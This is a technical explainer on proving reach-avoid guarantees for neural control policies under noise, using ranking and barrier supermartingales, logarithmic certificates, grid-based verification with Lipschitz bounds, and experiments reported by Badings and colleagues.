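RASMs combine two older ideas. The first, from program analysis, is the ranking supermartingale, which Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan used in 2013 to show that programs that make random choices eventually terminate. Its value falls by a fixed amount on average at each step until the program stops, so by the argument above, the program stops with probability one. However, it has no unsafe level, so it can't show that a run stays safe before then.

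In 2007, the control theorists Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas published a method for proving safety with stochastic barrier functions, which are low at the start, high in the unsafe set and never rise on average. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (Xue, 2024) traces this approach to Ville's inequality, the general form of the rule about the gambler's fortune. A barrier function limits the probability of ever entering the unsafe set, but even a perfect one doesn't prove that a robot will reach its goal, because the robot could circle safely forever.

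In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) combined barrier functions and ranking supermartingales into the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM). Without a target and with ε = 0, a RASM reduces to a barrier function, and without an unsafe set it reduces to a ranking supermartingale. Earlier methods for unlimited time mostly looked for polynomial certificates and needed the system and the policy to be polynomial too. Žikelić and colleagues represented V as a neural network. In their method, a learner trains the policy and a candidate V together, and a verifier looks for states where the candidate violates a condition. The learner retrains on those states, and the loop continues until the verifier accepts a candidate or time runs out.

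With a limit of three hours, the highest thresholds they proved were 93.3% for a two-dimensional linear system with noise, 92.1% for balancing an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for steering past two obstacles to a target. For comparison, they trained ranking supermartingales without regard to safety, then calculated the reach-avoid probabilities these implied. The results were 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks, with no result on the third, so it helps to train for reaching the target and staying safe at the same time.

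A proof at 93.3% needs a certificate V that is 15 times as high in the unsafe set as at the start, while a proof at 99.9999% needs one that is a million times as high. Badings and colleagues made such ratios manageable by training the logarithm of V.

### When no certificate turns up

The loop of Žikelić and colleagues returns "Unknown" if it runs out of time. In one experiment, they kept policies with little training fixed and searched only for a certificate, which failed on all three tasks. When they let the loop adjust the policy as well, it proved bounds of 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum. They describe this as repairing unsafe policies, but the failed searches alone don't show that the original policies were unsafe, because a search can also fail when the specification holds. The states that the verifier returns aren't evidence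 against the policy either, since they are only points where one candidate V broke a condition. Other evidence, such as enough failed runs, is needed to show that a policy violates its specification.

A search can miss a valid certificate because it covers too narrow a family of functions. The walker satisfies the specification at a threshold of 99.99998%, which allows one failure in five million runs. No function of the form b^(x−1) can prove this, because b would have to be above 9.05 for the function to reach five million at the unsafe state, and the function rises on average when b is above 9. But V(x) = (8.95^x − 1)/7.95 proves it, because V reaches 5.18 million at the unsafe state and still falls on average at every step.

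No RASM exists when the threshold exactly equals the walker's success probability, even though the specification holds. In that case L = 5,380,840, and the runs that reach the unsafe state have probability 1/L. V is at least L in that state, so these runs alone bring the average value of V at stopping to at least 1. But V starts at 1 or less and must fall by at least ε on average, so the same average would have to be below 1. A RASM does exist for every threshold below the walker's success probability.

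A converse result gives conditions under which a certificate must exist. For safety without a target, Xue proved in 2024 that a certificate exists exactly when the claim is true. The proof uses the probability of eventually leaving the safe set, as a function of the current state. This function is never negative, equals 1 outside the safe set, and inside the safe set equals its own expected value one step later. The exact failure probability is therefore a certificate for any true claim.

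Requiring the system to reach a target makes the problem harder, because a function that is only required not to rise can't rule out endless wandering. Xue's reach-avoid results therefore also assume either that every run enters the target or leaves the safe set in finite time with probability one, or that the threshold is strictly below the true reach-avoid probability. Xue also criticised RASMs for requiring the system to stay within some bounded region whatever the noise does. Many systems have no such region. For example, if a robot's position error follows a normal distribution, displacements of any size are possible.

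The 2024 reach-avoid results apply to a single initial state, whereas a reach-avoid specification covers a whole set. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) extended them to closed and bounded sets of initial states. However, the certificate known to exist for such a set may have jumps, while the neural networks and polynomials that computers search through are continuous. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) showed that a continuous certificate also exists if the true probability exceeds the threshold by some margin at every initial state and the noise is sufficiently spread out. Additive noise with a bounded probability density meets the noise condition.

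For polynomial systems, Xue gave a complete search procedure, meaning one that finds a polynomial certificate if the degree is high enough. These results give some reason to expect that true claims have certificates, but they help less with neural policies. A system with a neural policy is generally not polynomial, the conditions differ from those of a RASM, and the required degree may be too high for any computer to handle. Failure to find a certificate within three hours is therefore still inconclusive.

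### Certificates that change with time

A RASM gives little information about how long a run takes. For the walker, V(x) = 8^(x−1) shows that the average run takes at most 11.4 steps. Markov's inequality then guarantees only that at most one run in a million lasts longer than 11.4 million steps. In fact, the walker reaches its target within 19 steps with probability above 99.9999%.

A certificate that depends on the time left can prove such a claim. In *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) use a function R(x, i), where i is the number of steps remaining. Unlike V, R is high where success is likely. In its simplest form, R is at most 1 in the target and 0 in the unsafe set. When no steps remain, it is 0 everywhere outside the target. When steps remain and x is in neither set, R(x, i) must be at most the expected value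 of R(x′, i−1), where x′ is the next state. By induction on i, R(x, i) never exceeds the probability of success within i steps. For the walker, R can equal that probability, which from position 1 is 0.9 for one step and 0.981 for three.

On a continuous state space, R would have to jump from 1 to 0 at the edge of the target when no steps remain, which a polynomial can't do. Mazouz and colleagues therefore allow small violations of the conditions and subtract them from the result. If R(x, H) is at least γ at every initial state, the probability of success within H steps is at least

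γ − α_H − (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_H),

where α_H is the violation allowed in the target and the unsafe set with H steps left, and β_i is the violation allowed in the step condition with i steps left. A proof at 99.9999% would need all of these together to stay below one in a million. Mazouz and colleagues report their bounds to two decimals, so a value of 0.99 or 1.0 in their results doesn't show whether the method can reach such a threshold.

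The approach uses more functions, but each can be simpler. On a three-dimensional model of an aircraft, a single polynomial for all times gave a bound of 0.00 at degrees 10 and 20. At degree 24, it gave 0.90 for a claim with no time limit, after about seven minutes of computation. A separate polynomial of degree 6 for each step gave 0.98 in 69 seconds. However, the worst-case computation time grows with the cube of the number of steps. For claims with a time limit on the same model, the computation took about one minute for 10 steps and 19 minutes for 30.

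The version with a single function for all times also has a gap. Its condition for unlimited time, as Mazouz and colleagues print it, requires R not to fall on average but has nothing corresponding to the ε of a RASM. A system that never moves could meet the condition with R = 1 at its initial states and receive a success bound of 1 without ever reaching the target. The condition is sufficient only if something else ensures that every run ends, which is the first assumption in Xue's 2024 results. Normally distributed noise ensures this when the safe set is bounded, because it eventually pushes every run into the target or out of the safe set.

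## How a computer checks the certificate at every state

The walker's certificate is easy to check by hand, because V has to fall at only seven positions. The robot on the square floor has infinitely many positions, and its certificate, like its policy, is a neural network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. Badings and colleagues adapt a loop from Žikelić and colleagues, in which a learner produces candidates and a verifier checks them. The guarantee depends entirely on the verifier, so a badly trained candidate only wastes time. The verifier therefore has to be sound, meaning it never accepts a false claim, although it may reject some true ones.

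### Training a candidate

The loop starts from a pretrained policy. Badings and colleagues train it for 100,000 steps with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which takes less than 30 seconds on their two-dimensional tasks. On the square floor, this training penalizes distance from the centre and ignores the obstacles. It also penalizes policies whose Lipschitz constant is above 10. A Lipschitz constant bounds how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. With a constant of 10, moving the robot by 0.01 changes the action by at most 0.1, where each distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates.

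The certificate comes next. On the square floor, the closest initial and unsafe states are only about 0.7 apart, so a RASM for 99.9999%, which has to rise from 1 to a million between them, would need a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4 million. Badings and colleagues therefore train a network to represent the logarithm of a RASM, which they call a logarithmic RASM, or logRASM. Let V now stand for this logarithm. The three conditions become:

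1. V(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
2. V(x) ≥ ln(1/(1−ρ)) at every unsafe state. For ρ = 0.999999, this level is about 13.8.
3. ln E[exp(V(f(x, π(x), ω)))] ≤ V(x) − ε for some fixed ε > 0, at every state outside the target where V is below that level.

The smallest possible Lipschitz constant on the square floor falls from 1.4 million to about 20.

The learner measures how badly a candidate breaks these conditions with a loss, a number that training tries to bring down to zero. At 99.9999%, the loss is L₀ + L_U + 10·L_E, with one term per condition:

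- L₀ is the largest value of max(V(x) + 0.1, 0) over a sample of initial states.
- L_U is the largest value of max(13.8 − V(x) + 0.1, 0) over a sample of unsafe states, divided by 13.8.
- L_E is the average of max(A(x) − V(x) + τK′ + 0.01, 0) over a sample of states outside the target. Here A(x) is an estimate of the left side of the third condition from 16 random noise values.

The constants 0.1 and 0.01 make the candidate satisfy the conditions with a small margin, and the term τK′ adds further margin that the verifier will need. Only L_E depends on the policy, so the learner changes the policy only to make V fall faster. The policy's learning rate is one tenth of the certificate's.

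A loss of zero does not prove that the certificate is valid, because the loss is computed from a limited number of states and only 16 noise values for each. If one noise value in a thousand raises V sharply, a sample of 16 will usually miss it. Žikelić and colleagues proved a result in the other direction for their version of the loop. If a certificate passes the verifier and the networks' Lipschitz constants are below the learner's limits, the training loss tends to zero as the number of noise samples grows, so training is at least directed towards certificates that the verifier accepts.

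### Bounding the certificate within a cell

The verifier covers the state space with small boxes called cells and checks all the states in a cell together. The mesh size τ sets the cells' size. In d dimensions, a cell contains every state that differs from its centre by at most τ/d in each coordinate, so the differences add up to at most τ. In two dimensions, each cell is therefore τ wide. Badings and colleagues start with τ = 0.01, which divides the square floor into 200 × 200 = 40,000 cells.

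The first two conditions restrict the value of V itself, so the verifier needs the highest and lowest values that V takes within a cell. It can't calculate these exactly, but interval bound propagation gives a range guaranteed to contain them. The method replaces each input with an interval and works through the network layer by layer, calculating an interval that must contain each neuron's output.

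A small network that Badings and colleagues use for another purpose shows how this works. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂), output = h₁ + 2h₂.

ReLU is an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose that a network's two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The first hidden neuron computes 4x₁ − x₂, which lies between 2.5 and 3.5. The second computes −x₁ + x₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and ReLU turns this range into 0 to 0.2. The output is the first value plus twice the second, so the calculated range is 2.5 to 3.9. This is wider than the true range of 2.7 to 3.5 because the method treats the hidden neurons as independent, although no single input makes both of them as large as possible.

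The verifier uses these limits to check that V's upper limit is at most 0 in every cell that touches the initial set, and that V's lower limit is at least 13.8 in every cell that touches the unsafe set. A cell that only partly overlaps one of these sets must still meet that set's condition over the whole cell.

### Checking the expected fall

The third condition is harder because it also involves the policy, the rules of motion and the noise. Instead of pushing a whole cell through all of these, the verifier tests the condition at the cell's centre and adds a margin for the other states. It requires

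ln E[exp(V(f(c, π(c), ω)))] < V_LB − τK,

where c is the centre, V_LB is the lower limit of V in the cell, and

K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1).

L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the rules of motion and the policy. The formula for K comes from tracing a small change in position through one step of the system. If the robot is at x instead of c, its position differs by at most τ and its action by at most L_π·τ. Under the same noise, its next position then differs by at most L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ, and V there differs by at most K·τ.

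For each noise value, V can be higher by at most τK, so exp(V) and its average can each be higher by at most a factor of exp(τK). The logarithm of the average therefore rises by at most τK, which equals the margin. So the expected value at x is below V_LB, which is no higher than V(x). Because there are finitely many cells, the smallest gap among them is above zero and can serve as the fixed ε that the proof of the bound requires.

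Using the logarithm also makes this margin much smaller. In one example, Badings and colleagues take a threshold of 0.9999 and a cell where V is at least 5, so exp(V) is at least 148.4. Their numbers correspond to K = 20 and τ = 0.001, which give a margin of 0.02 on V. The average of exp(V) after one step must then be below 145.5. A check of exp(V) with a single Lipschitz constant would need a constant of 200,000, because exp(V) can be as high as 10,000. The margin would then be 200, and the average would have to be below −51.6, which is impossible because exp(V) is always positive. The cells would have to be more than 60 times narrower to bring the bound back to 145.5.

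The actual verifier uses a better formula for K, which treats changes in the position and changes in the action separately:

K = L_V · (L_f,x + L_f,u · L_π).

On the square floor, the constants for position and action are L_f,x = 3 and L_f,u = 0.2. After training at 99.9999%, the bounds averaged 65.4 for the certificate and 5.25 for the policy over ten training runs. These figures give K ≈ 265, compared with about 1,230 from the simpler formula. At a mesh size of 0.01, a cell still passes only if V falls by more than 2.65 in one step, so many of the cells will need to be smaller.

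This margin is larger than necessary in most places. The constant L_f,x is as high as 3 only because the robot's response changes quickly near the obstacles. Elsewhere, if the action doesn't change, shifting the starting point of a step shifts its end point by the same distance, so a constant of 1 would be enough. That would roughly halve K, but the verifier uses the same constants everywhere.

### Averaging over the noise without sampling

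The verifier still has to find an upper limit for the average of exp(V) at the next state, taken over the noise, at each centre. It divides the range of the noise into cells whose exact probabilities are known. For each noise cell, it uses interval bound propagation to find an upper limit for exp(V). It then multiplies each limit by the probability of its cell and adds up the results. The sum can't be lower than the true average. An estimate from random samples could be too low, so a proof based on it would hold only with some level of confidence.

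Suppose that V rises by 20 per unit of distance along one coordinate. On the square floor, the noise term 0.05·ω then multiplies exp(V) by e^ω, where ω lies between −1 and 1. The true average of e^ω is 1.086. With only four equal intervals, which have probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, the upper limit is

(1/8)·e^(−0.5) + (3/8)·e⁰ + (3/8)·e^(0.5) + (1/8)·e¹ ≈ 1.41.

With 24 intervals it is 1.13. To offset the noise, the policy's action must reduce V by 0.34 with four intervals and by 0.12 with 24, although the true effect of the noise is only 0.08.

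Badings and colleagues divide the noise into 24 intervals per coordinate on the square floor, which gives 576 noise cells. They use 144 noise cells on the other two-dimensional tasks, where the noise is weaker. Checking all 40,000 initial cells against 576 noise cells takes about 23 million evaluations of the certificate network, which a graphics card can run in parallel.

The learner uses random samples, but they affect only which candidate it produces. The verifier draws no random numbers, so the final bound has no confidence level. The verifier's result depends only on the networks, the equations and, in practice, the accuracy of the computer's arithmetic. The method requires the exact noise distribution. Badings and colleagues also assume that the noise is bounded, so that a finite number of cells of limited size can cover it.

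### Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant

The margin depends on the Lipschitz constants L_V and L_π, but calculating them exactly is intractable for large networks. The verifier can use any upper bound instead, and the simplest is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. The activation functions in these networks have a constant of 1, so only the weight matrices affect the product. If distance is measured as the sum of absolute differences between coordinates, a matrix's constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any of its columns.

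For the small network above, the matrices are

A₁ = [4, −1; −1, 1] and A₂ = [1, 2],

where a semicolon separates rows. The columns of A₁ add up to 5 and 2, and those of A₂ are 1 and 2. The bound is therefore 5 · 2 = 10. Žikelić and colleagues used this method.

The product is too high because it combines the worst case of each layer, and these may not occur together. In the example, the first input acts mainly on the first hidden neuron, but the output depends more on the second. Badings and colleagues correct for this by weighting each neuron according to its effect on the output. They calculate the weights in one backward pass:

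1. Give every output a weight of 1 and start with the last matrix.
2. For each column, multiply the size of each entry by the weight of the neuron that it feeds into, and add up the results.
3. Take the largest column total as the constant of this layer.
4. Divide every column total by this constant to get the weights of the neurons in the layer before.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the previous matrix until the inputs are reached, then multiply the layer constants.

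For A₂, the totals are 1 and 2, so the layer constant is 2 and the hidden neurons get weights of 1/2 and 1. For A₁, the totals are 4/2 + 1 = 3 and 1/2 + 1 = 1.5, so the layer constant is 3. The bound is 3 · 2 = 6 instead of 10. Badings and colleagues proved that no other choice of weights gives a smaller bound when the layer constants are multiplied in this way.

The weighted bound still ignores the signs of the matrix entries, so it misses cases where one path through the network cancels another. Averaged activation operators, a technique from earlier work that Badings and colleagues combined with the weights, recover some of this. The ReLU function is the average of two simpler functions:

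ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

The first half passes its input on without changing the sign, so for that half the two matrices can be multiplied before taking the norm. The product is A₂A₁ = [2, 1], in which −1 partly cancels 4. Its constant is 2 with or without the weights. The other half keeps the earlier bound. Averaging the two gives (2 + 10)/2 = 6 without weights and (2 + 6)/2 = 4 with them.

In this example, 4 is exact, because when the first hidden neuron is active and the second is not, the output is 4x₁ − x₂, which changes four times as fast as x₁. For larger networks, a gap usually remains. The number of terms to average doubles with every extra layer, but a network with three hidden layers has only eight.

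### Comparison with LipBaB

Slower methods can find tighter bounds. One such program, LipBaB, keeps improving its bound on a network's Lipschitz constant for as long as it runs. Badings and colleagues ran it for up to ten minutes on the networks from their finished proofs. The table shows average results for the certificates at 99.9999%. The last column is LipBaB's lower bound on the true constant.

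| Task | Weighted and averaged bound | First LipBaB bound | LipBaB bound after up to ten minutes | True constant is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.7 | 176.8 | 106.2 | 15.2 |
| Linear system, harder layout | 545.2 | 776.6 | 420.6 | 91.7 |
| Inverted pendulum | 120.1 | 126.7 | 81.2 | 66.8 |
| Square floor | 65.4 | 76.6 | 52.6 | 40.7 |

The weighted method takes 0.2 seconds the first time and 0.0002 seconds once the code has been compiled. LipBaB takes 0.5 seconds to produce its first bound, which is on average 40% higher than the weighted method's, and usually more than 100 seconds to produce a better one. On the square floor, LipBaB's final bounds for the two networks would lower K from about 265 to 196, which would allow cells about 1.35 times as wide and so almost halve their number. But a whole check takes only about 20 seconds, so running LipBaB for minutes in every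 round would take far more time than it saved.

The comparison may somewhat favour the weighted method because the learner's loss contains K′ = K + L_V, so training pushes the networks towards weights that make this particular bound low. That helps the loop, but the results may not carry over to networks trained in another way. On the linear system, the bound could still be more than five times too high, since the true constant may be as low as 15.2.

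### Refinement and counterexamples

When a cell fails, either V breaks a condition there or the verifier's margins are too large. Smaller cells help only in the second case. The verifier therefore looks for hard violations, which are single states that show V is not a logRASM. For instance, if the centre of a cell is an initial state and V is 0.2 there, V fails however small the cells are. If V is −0.1 there but its upper limit over the cell is 0.2, V might pass with smaller cells.

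As long as there are no hard violations, the verifier splits the failed cells and checks only the new ones, since a cell that has passed doesn't need another check. This saves a lot of work compared with refining the whole grid, as Žikelić and colleagues did in each round. The verifier also adjusts the new mesh size to how badly the cell failed. For the third condition, it calculates a suggested mesh size of about

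0.8 · (V(c) − A)/K,

where A is the value on the left side of the condition at the centre c. The factor 0.8 allows for nearby states that need slightly smaller cells.

For example, let V(c) = 5, A = 4 and K = 265. V falls by 1 at the centre, but at a mesh size of 0.01 the margin is 265 × 0.01 = 2.65, which is more than 1, so the cell fails. The suggested mesh size is 0.003, and 16 new cells are enough to cover the old one. Making the cells ten times narrower, the most the verifier allows in one refinement on two-dimensional tasks, would create 100.

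If the verifier finds a hard violation, it stops refining and returns all the failed states to the learner as counterexamples. The learner stores up to 30,000 of them and replaces half of this store in each round. Each training batch is one quarter counterexamples and three quarters random states. The learner then retrains both the certificate and the policy, and the next round begins. A typical task takes 3 to 10 rounds.

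The mesh size τ in the training loss also changes from round to round. A large τ forces V to fall steeply, which makes the candidate easier to check but harder to train. On the square floor, Badings and colleagues start τ at 0.01 and multiply it by 0.8 after each round, so if the early candidates fail, later ones are easier to train but need smaller cells and more time to check.

Because the learner also adjusts the policy, the policy that passes the check differs from the pretrained one, and the proof applies only to the final version. Freezing the policy's weights would avoid this but makes the search harder, as failed attempts by Žikelić and colleagues showed.

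### The cost of extra dimensions

The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of coordinates in the state. If the state has d coordinates, each running from −1 to 1, covering the space at mesh size τ takes (d/τ)^d cells.

| Dimensions | Cells at mesh size 0.01 | Cells at mesh size 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 4 million |
| 3 | 27 million | 27 billion |
| 4 | 26 billion | 260 trillion |
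| 6 | 4.7 × 10¹⁶ | 4.7 × 10²² |

A drone's state has six dimensions for position and velocity alone, and more for orientation. At 0.01 and a billion cells per second, the first pass over just six dimensions would take a year and a half.

Badings and colleagues reduce the number of cells by starting with larger ones. They use a mesh size of 0.04 in three dimensions, which gives about 420,000 cells, and 0.06 in four. They also limit how finely the verifier can split a failed cell in one step, because splitting a four-dimensional cell into cells a tenth as wide produces 10,000 of them. Local refinement helps most when only a small part of the space needs fine cells, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with dimension.

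Loose Lipschitz bounds also increase the number of cells more in higher dimensions. If K is twice as large as necessary, the cells have to be half as wide, which means 4 times as many in two dimensions and 16 times as many in four. The noise has to be divided into cells too, and this also becomes harder with more dimensions. For a three-dimensional task with noise in every coordinate, Badings and colleagues used 216 noise cells, which is more than the 144 they used on most two-dimensional tasks but allows only 6 intervals per coordinate instead of 12.

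### Other ways to check a certificate

Interval bound propagation could in principle also check the third condition without Lipschitz constants, but the verifier would need piecewise linear upper and lower limits on the rules of motion in each cell. Badings and colleagues did not try this.

Another option is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The verifier would use it to search for a state where V breaks a condition. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the condition holds everywhere, and the check needs no cells or margins. However, each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, so a certificate with 384 hidden neurons has up to 2³⁸⁴ combinations. Solvers can rule out many of them at once, but Badings and colleagues consider the approach unsuitable for large networks. Averaging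 over the noise complicates the constraints further.

Branch-and-bound methods start with large regions, bound V in each one, and split only the regions where the bounds don't show whether the certificate's conditions hold. Local refinement works similarly. Both methods become harder to apply as dimensions are added, because the number of regions grows.

In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann verify policies without starting from a certificate. They group states into a simplified model that includes every transition the policy can cause, and use counterexamples to split groups that are too coarse. The method previously covered systems with several possible outcomes but no probabilities for them, and they extended it to probabilistic systems.

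## What the experiments at 99.9999% did and found

Badings and colleagues tested their method on seven tasks and proved a threshold of 99.9999% on five. The results leave little doubt that the method can prove much higher thresholds than its predecessor. They are weaker evidence of how the method would handle a policy that fails about once in a million runs, because those five tasks all allow a policy that never fails.

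### The tasks and the rules

Three of the tasks come from Žikelić and colleagues: a linear system, an inverted pendulum and the square floor.

| Task | State coordinates | What the policy has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | Move from just outside a central square into it, with the unsafe areas far away |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | Start near the edge and get past an unsafe box to the same square |
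| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Bring a tilted pendulum closer to upright and nearly to rest |
| Square floor | 2 | Reach the middle without touching the two obstacles |
| Triple integrator | 3 | Do the same as in the linear system, with one more coordinate |
| Planar robot | 3 | Cross a plane diagonally past four unsafe areas |
| Drone | 4 | Fly from one corner of a square to the opposite one |

In every task, each noise value ω lies between −1 and 1 and has a triangular distribution with density 1 − |ω|, so values near the ends are rare. The equations multiply ω by 0.05 on the square floor and by 0.005 to 0.02 on the other tasks.

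For each task and threshold, Badings and colleagues ran the learner-verifier loop ten times, each with a different seed, a number that fixes random choices such as which states the learner samples. Each run had 30 minutes on a workstation with a high-end graphics card. The researchers counted a task as failed at a given threshold if three or more of the ten runs timed out. The drone task had a longer time limit and used networks with two hidden layers instead of three.

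### What each improvement contributed

The method differs from its predecessor mainly in that it trains the logarithm of the certificate and computes tighter Lipschitz bounds. To separate the two effects, Badings and colleagues compared the full method with three reduced versions: one with only the logarithm, one with only the tighter bounds, and a baseline with neither. The table shows the highest threshold each version proved on the two-dimensional tasks and the average time in seconds.

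| Task | Full method | Logarithm only | Tighter bounds only | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.999999 (42) | 0.999999 (51) | 0.9999 (545) | 0.999 (699) |
| Linear system, harder layout | 0.999999 (175) | 0.99 (668) | none | none |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.999999 (137) | 0.999999 (218) | 0.9 (191) | 0.8 (721) |
| Square floor | 0.999999 (137) | 0.999999 (227) | 0.99 (391) | 0.8 (252) |

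Raising the threshold has little effect on the full method's running time. On the linear system, the method takes 47 seconds at a threshold of 0.8 and 42 seconds at 0.999999. On the other three tasks, the time at most doubles. The baseline takes 88 seconds on the linear system at 0.8 and 699 seconds at 0.999, and it fails at 0.9999.

The logarithm explains most of this difference. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.999999 multiplies the level an ordinary certificate must reach in the unsafe set by 200,000, but multiplies the logarithm of that level by only 8.6. The Lipschitz bound of the trained logarithmic certificates grows about eightfold on the square floor, from 8 to 65, and only roughly doubles on the easier linear system, from 39 to 84.

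The tighter Lipschitz bounds matter most when the unsafe set is close to the start. The distance between them is 0.4 in the harder layout and 1.15 in the easier one, so the certificate has to rise almost three times as steeply in the harder layout. There, the logarithm alone proves at most 0.99, and the tighter bounds alone prove nothing. Together they prove 0.999999, with one timeout in ten attempts.

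The baseline is Badings and colleagues' own version of the method of Žikelić and colleagues. It keeps the local refinement of cells and the better formula for the margin, and had a time limit of 30 minutes instead of three hours. It reached 99.9% on the linear system, up from the earlier 93.3%, but only 80% on the pendulum, where Žikelić and colleagues had proved 92.1%. All four versions shared settings such as the weight of 10 on the third loss term, although the versions without the logarithm used a different loss function. Separate settings might have helped those versions somewhat, but hardly enough to close a gap between 80% and 99.9999%.

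### Three and four dimensions

On the triple integrator, the full method proved the 0.999999 reach-avoid threshold in an average of 454 seconds. Using the logarithm alone also proved it, but took about 20 minutes. With only the tighter bounds, the highest threshold proved was 0.9, with two timeouts. The baseline proved no threshold of 0.9 or above.

The planar robot was harder. The full method took about five minutes at thresholds of 0.8 to 0.99 and about seven at 0.9999, where one attempt timed out. It produced no result at 0.999999, and the three reduced versions produced none at any threshold.

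Badings and colleagues describe the drone experiment as preliminary. They allowed 90 minutes and reached thresholds of up to 0.9999, but only five of the ten attempts succeeded. Under the rule for the other tasks, this result would count as a failure.

### Policies from other training algorithms

In the main experiments, every policy came from the same training algorithm, which penalized large Lipschitz constants. A user's own policy would probably not have been trained this way, so Badings and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional tasks at 0.999999 with policies from four other reinforcement learning algorithms (TRPO, TQC, SAC and A2C). They used a standard software library with its default settings and no Lipschitz penalty, and trained each policy for 10,000, 100,000 or a million steps.

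The experiments used two settings of the learner's loss function. One put a weight of 10 on the third loss term and used a loss mesh size of 0.0005, and the other used a weight of 0.1 and a mesh size of 0.001. With the higher weight, five of the pendulum's twelve combinations of algorithm and training length failed. With the lower weight, all twelve succeeded, but TQC and SAC policies trained for a million steps failed on the square floor and on the harder linear layout, where they had succeeded with the higher weight.

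Every combination of task, algorithm and training length thus succeeded with at least one of the two settings. Badings and colleagues conclude that the method is reasonably robust to the input policy, but that it is hard to find settings that suit all tasks. A user with a new policy will probably need to try several settings.

These results also show why a timeout does not prove that a policy falls short of the threshold. The SAC policies that timed out on the square floor under one setting led to finished proofs under the other, so the search caused the timeouts.

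### What ten seeds measure

Ten successes in ten attempts measure how reliably the procedure finishes, rather than the reliability of any one policy. Each attempt that finishes produces its own policy and proof, and if the verifier is sound, each policy has a failure probability of at most one in a million. An attempt that times out produces no claim about a policy.

Ten attempts are a small sample for estimating how often the procedure finishes. By the zero-failure rule, ten successes in ten attempts support a finishing rate of at least 74% at 95% confidence, since 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74. If any of the ten attempts fail, the exact lower bound is below 74%.

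| Attempts that finished | Finishing rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% |
| 5 of 10 | 22% |

The last row applies to the drone. The line between success and failure is also rather arbitrary with such a small sample. A method that finishes 80% of the time has a 32% chance of three or more timeouts in ten attempts, so a "none" in the results may partly be bad luck.

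Verification takes more computing time when few attempts finish, but this does not weaken the proofs that do. Statistical testing needs a correction when a user selects the best of several policies. With a sound verifier, a user can make a hundred attempts and keep the only one that finishes, because the proof for that policy doesn't depend on the other 99.

### The policy that comes out is a new one

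Badings and colleagues acknowledge that a finished proof from their loop solves policy synthesis, not the policy verification named in the paper's title, because the learner also adjusts the policy. Verification checks whether a given policy meets the specification, while synthesis looks for any policy that does.

Adjusting the policies during the loop may account for much of the success. On the linear system, the loop finished in an average of 55 seconds when it started from TRPO policies trained for 10,000 steps, and in 67 seconds when they were trained for a million, so the extra training didn't help. On the square floor, the main experiments started from policies whose training had ignored the obstacles. Badings and colleagues don't report how much the policies changed, or any experiment in which the policy stayed fixed.

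This helps a developer who is free to install the new policy, because the loop can repair a bad policy as well as verify a good one. But the learner's loss covers only what makes the certificate valid and leaves out the original reward. If a developer trained a warehouse robot to save battery power or move smoothly, the loop may undo some of that training, so the developer would have to repeat any tests of these qualities on the new policy.

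If the weights change during the search for a proof, the finished proof does not show whether the policy already in service was safe. An accident investigator checking whether the installed controller met its specification would need a method that keeps the weights fixed, which makes a proof harder to find.

### Tasks that allow a policy never to fail

In the easier linear system, the state is a pair of coordinates x₁ and x₂, and the action u is a single number between −1 and 1. The next state is

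x₁′ = x₁ + 0.045·x₂ + 0.45·u + 0.01·ω₁,
x₂′ = 0.9·x₂ + 0.5·u + 0.005·ω₂.

The target is the square where both coordinates lie between −0.2 and 0.2. On the right-hand side, runs start with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.25 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. The action u = −0.2 then gives

- x₁′ of at least 0.2 − 0.0045 − 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.0955 and at most 0.25 + 0.0045 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1745,
- x₂′ of at least −0.09 − 0.1 − 0.005 = −0.195 and at most 0.09 − 0.1 + 0.005 = −0.005.

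Both ranges lie inside the target for every possible noise value. Applying u = +0.2 works the same way from the left-hand side. A policy can therefore succeed in one step with probability exactly 1. Even the linear policy u = −0.8·x₁ does this, and a network with two ReLU neurons can compute it.

The unsafe areas are more than one unit away from the start, so a run would need several bad actions in a row to reach them. On such a task, a benchmark result at 99.9999% can't show whether a method works on policies that fail very rarely or only on policies that never fail.

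The other four tasks with a result at 99.9999% also allow a success probability of 1:

- **Triple integrator.** A single step is enough here too. An action of −0.205 from the right-hand starts, or +0.205 from the left, puts all three coordinates inside the target for every noise value.
- **Square floor.** The hand-written rule described earlier reaches the middle within six steps.
- **Inverted pendulum.** The motor is strong enough to bring the next angular velocity within 0.02 of any chosen value up to 0.6. If it swings the pendulum inwards at 0.6 until the angle is below 0.18 and then stops it, the pendulum is in the target within eight steps. A network would have to replace the sudden switch with a steep ramp, which still succeeds with probability 1.
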